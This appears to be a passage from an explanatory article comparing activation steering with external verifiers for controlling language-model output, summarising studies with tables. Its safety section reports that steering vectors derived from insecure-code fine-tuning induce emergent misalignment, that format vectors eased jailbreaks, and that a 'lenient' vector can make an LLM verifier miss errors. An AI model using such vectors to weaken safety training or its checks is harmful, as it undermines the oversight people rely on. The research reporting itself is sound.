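Rahman and colleagues tested CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five pairs of alternatives, including Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and NumPy and CuPy. When the prompt left the choice open, the models mostly picked the more common option. Steering shifted this preference in all three models. It controlled CodeGemma's choice almost completely on every pair but affected Llama less consistently. Rare libraries such as CuPy were harder to induce than common ones.

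The vectors often made the model use their target language or library even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite one. This shows that the method is strong, but also that a badly chosen vector can override the user's request. Stronger steering increased use of the target library until the code became repetitive or incomplete. Another language model classified the outputs, and Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the code worked.

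A simple program can check which language or library a piece of code uses, so a verifier could enforce the same choice. If the model hardly ever writes CuPy, the verifier would have to reject many attempts, which would take a lot of compute. Steering makes the wanted library more likely on each attempt.

An earlier study, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024), used steering to correct mistakes. StarCoderBase models with 1 and 7 billion parameters filled in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha took programs for which a model predicted the correct type and edited them without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable, until the model got the type wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had invented.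 The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the original and edited programs.

The table shows the percentage of wrong Python predictions that steering corrected in programs not used to build the vector. A random vector served as a control.

| Change to the program | 1B, steering | 1B, random vector | 7B, steering | 7B, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
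| Remove other annotations | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All of these | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

The same vector corrected many mistakes with different right answers, so it was not pushing the model towards a particular type, and its effect depended on the context. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it activated a general ability to predict types, which the changes had disrupted. A vector built from TypeScript programs worked almost as well on renamed Python types, correcting 85% of the mistakes.

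The test contained only wrong predictions, so it does not show how many correct ones the vector would make wrong. Steering also changed `Repository` to `dict`, the type the programmer wanted. A type checker could have rejected `Repository` as an undefined name, but it could not have identified the intended type.

### Blocking regular expressions

The company Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests and wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions. Neither better prompts nor asking a second model to rewrite the tests had solved the problem. The research group Tilde then tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Tilde's system found the features for regular expressions and suppressed them when they became active.

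The interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that the result, if right, is the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that arose in practice. In Tilde's comparison, the autoencoder features did better than directions learned from labelled examples. Marks was surprised that steering gave finer control than a prompt. The prompt was so long that the model had trouble following all of it, and fixing one instruction made the model break others. Marks thought there was about a 30% chance that Tilde had merely been unlucky with its labelled examples, and wanted independent confirmation that a simple change to the prompt would not work.

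Tilde had not tested a verifier, which was an obvious alternative. A program can easily find regular expressions in code and make the model try again. Marks thought that the model would have to rewrite whole blocks, not just the offending lines, so each retry would take more compute.

It is still unclear how well sparse autoencoders steer in general. In AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, they did worse than several simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal, reporting that autoencoders can outperform such baselines.

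### The JSON test

The most striking failure comes from a blog post, *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (Panahi, 2026), which tested steering on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model had to find personal data in texts and return it as a JSON list. The title refers to sparse autoencoders, but the steering vector was the difference between average activations on good and bad outputs, computed from 100 pairs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were valid JSON.

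| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8 | 24.4 |
| Four middle layers fine-tuned | 67.4 | 42.2 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 96.6 | 36.8 |

The steered model wrote fragments such as `{"text: john@example.com, label": email}`, with about the right symbols in the wrong places. One would expect this if the vector made the text more like JSON without helping the model keep track of open quotation marks.

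However, the test involved one author, one very small model and one task. The bad examples included both malformed JSON and valid JSON with the wrong data, so the vector mixed two contrasts. The test included no random vector for comparison, so any vector of this size might have done similar damage. The vectors may also have been poor. Panahi used the same setup to steer the model's formality, choice of topic and helpfulness, and only helpfulness improved significantly, from 1.84 to 2.18 on a five-point scale (p = 0.042). That result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three traits.

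Panahi then applied a mask to a fine-tuned model and reports that valid output rose from 98.0% to 100%, but a repair library fixed 13.8% of the outputs. Only 86.2% were valid as written, fewer than without the mask. If the repair failed, the software returned an empty list, which always counts as valid JSON. Panahi attributes the repairs to outputs that reached the 512-token limit. The published code also checks only the first character of each token and allows any token inside a string, so the mask is not exact. The F1 score for the extracted data fell from 0.90 to 0.86, and the running time rose by 82%.

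### Traits, knowledge and text quality

Steering does better on traits such as tone and personality. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on 50 behaviours with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with a prompt that asked the same model for the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
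|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. For formatting, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters.

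The answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44 compared with about 80 for prompting, and less coherent, averaging 49 compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering much stronger than anyone would use in practice. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, which may not suit every behaviour.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar trade-off when they steered summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering could control the topic, sentiment and reading level. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary meant to sound positive, and then repeated the same words.

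Steering most clearly outperformed prompting in small models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Llama was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering. But small models also lost quality at lower steering strengths than larger ones did.

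### Predicting which vectors will work

Steering that works on average can still have no effect on a particular input, or the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 sets of two-choice questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the vector clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones. If these differences point in many directions, no single vector can represent the behaviour well.

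In Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, a single number predicts much of the difference between good and bad vectors:

signal-to-noise ratio = (distance between the two averages)² / (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

If the averages are 4 units apart and the variances add up to 8, the ratio of the squared distance to the summed variances is 16/8 = 2. If the variances add up to 32, the ratio is 0.5, although the vector is the same. Across 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering.

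Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the size of the difference and the success of steering. The two results may be compatible, because the size of the difference does not measure how widely the examples scatter. The tasks also differed. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering damaged the quality of longer texts. A high ratio is therefore a reason to try a vector, but the vector still needs to be tested on the intended task.

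### Effects on safety

A vector can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its purpose. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on other subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026; not the Cao team behind *DConstrain*) looked for the same effect from steering. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, and added the difference to the original model.

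The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests to which each model gave a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones, and their answers contained less stray code. A vector built from a narrow coding task can therefore change much more than a model's coding, and nobody can tell this from the numbers in the vector. The result does not show that steering is unsafe in general, since vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

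Steering can have side effects even when its aim is harmless. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which vectors meant to enforce formats such as JSON made it easier to jailbreak models, or get around their safety training. Zhang, Lu and Li showed that grammar constraints can also weaken safety.

### The two methods criterion by criterion

| Criterion | External verifier | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
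| Guarantee | Output that a sound checker accepts has the property it checks | None for any single output |
| Visibility of failure | The user sees a rejection, but not a fault outside the rules | The user has to evaluate the output separately |
| Dependence on the model's internals | None for the verdict | Each vector fits one model and layer |
| Side effects | Masks can distort the model's choices, and incomplete checkers block valid programs | Strong pushes reduce relevance and coherence, and some vectors weaken safety |
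| Access needed | Text for checks on finished programs, token probabilities for masks | The model's hidden state |
| Range of goals | Anything a program can decide | Anything that examples can illustrate, with uneven success |

Steering failures are hard to notice because steering includes no check of the output. Panahi ran a parser and found that steering had broken the JSON. Lucchetti and Guha could count the corrected types because they already knew the right answers. Without such a check, the user sees only text that may or may not show the intended behaviour. Verifiers also miss faults because of the specification gap, but a user can at least read a verifier's rules and work out what they leave unchecked.

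A verifier's guarantee holds however weak the model is, but activation steering works only as well as the model represents the behaviour. This difference is particularly important for small models. A developer who replaces or even fine-tunes the model should build and test the steering vector again.

Activation steering has an advantage over verifiers for goals that no program can check, such as a warmer tone or simpler language. The main alternative for these goals is prompting, which needs no access to the model's internals and usually doesn't make the text worse. Steering is most useful where prompting is weak, as in the smallest models or with instructions so long that the model no longer follows all of them. It also acts while the model is writing, so it can reduce the number of faulty attempts, whereas a verifier can only reject them.

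### Combining steering with prompts and verifiers

Braun and colleagues got the best balance between control and quality by combining moderate activation steering with a prompt for the same behavior. The combination had a stronger effect than either method alone, so the steering could be weaker.

Steering could also reduce the number of programs a verifier has to check. Suppose a program must obey 20 independent rules and the model breaks each one 10% of the time. Then 0.9^20, or 12%, of programs obey all of them, and it takes about eight attempts on average to get one that does. If steering reduced each failure rate to 1%, 82% of programs would pass and the average would fall to 1.2 attempts. The verifier would still check every program, so the guarantee would not depend on the steering. In practice, applying 20 vectors at once could make them interfere with one another or damage the code,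 which would offset some of the gain.

Panahi recommends steering for content and constrained decoding for format, but did not test the two together. The JSON results suggest that a steering vector could damage the model's ability to produce valid syntax. This would lower the feasible mass, and a mask would then force valid output from a model that put most of its probability on tokens the mask forbids. A developer can check for such damage by running the same tests at several values of α, including zero, and comparing the pass rates.

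### When the verifier is itself a model

Steering can also adjust a verifier that is itself a language model. Such a verifier reads a solution step by step, writes comments and gives a verdict. It has no fixed rules, so it can be too lenient or too strict.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied this with solutions to mathematics problems. (They are not the Zhou team that translated C into Rust.) They suspected that a verifier's verdict on a step is largely set before it writes the paragraph about that step. To test this, they ran the verifier 16 times on the same faulty solution and recorded its hidden state at the paragraph break just before it judged the faulty step. The average difference in hidden state between the runs that caught the error and those that missed it gave a "strict" vector. They built a "lenient" vector in the same way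 from correct solutions.

Both vectors worked on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At the best settings, the strict one reduced missed errors by a third and the lenient one reduced false rejections by 57%. But adding the strict vector everywhere also made the verifier reject more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the steering conditional:

1. Before the verifier starts writing, a small classifier reads its hidden state and estimates whether the solution is correct.
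2. If the solution looks wrong, the system selects the strict vector. If it looks right, the system selects the lenient one. In uncertain cases, it does not steer.
3. At each paragraph break, the system adds the vector only if the hidden state does not already point in that direction.

The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Each score combines the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepted and the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first error. "Vote" means a majority vote over four attempts on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify, which has harder problems.

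| Verifier and benchmark | Prompt only | Vote | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| FARE 20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 | 51.1 |

Steering matched or beat voting with a quarter to a seventh of the computation. It also improved FARE, a model already fine-tuned as a verifier, so the gains from steering and fine-tuning can add up. On ProcessBench, the steered 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 71.6, but the larger model had no steering.

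These verifiers remain far less reliable than a compiler or proof checker. On Hard2Verify, the steered 8-billion-parameter model found the first error in only 21.5% of faulty solutions, and FARE found it in 37.3%. Anyone who can edit the verifier's hidden state can also use the lenient vector to make it overlook more errors.
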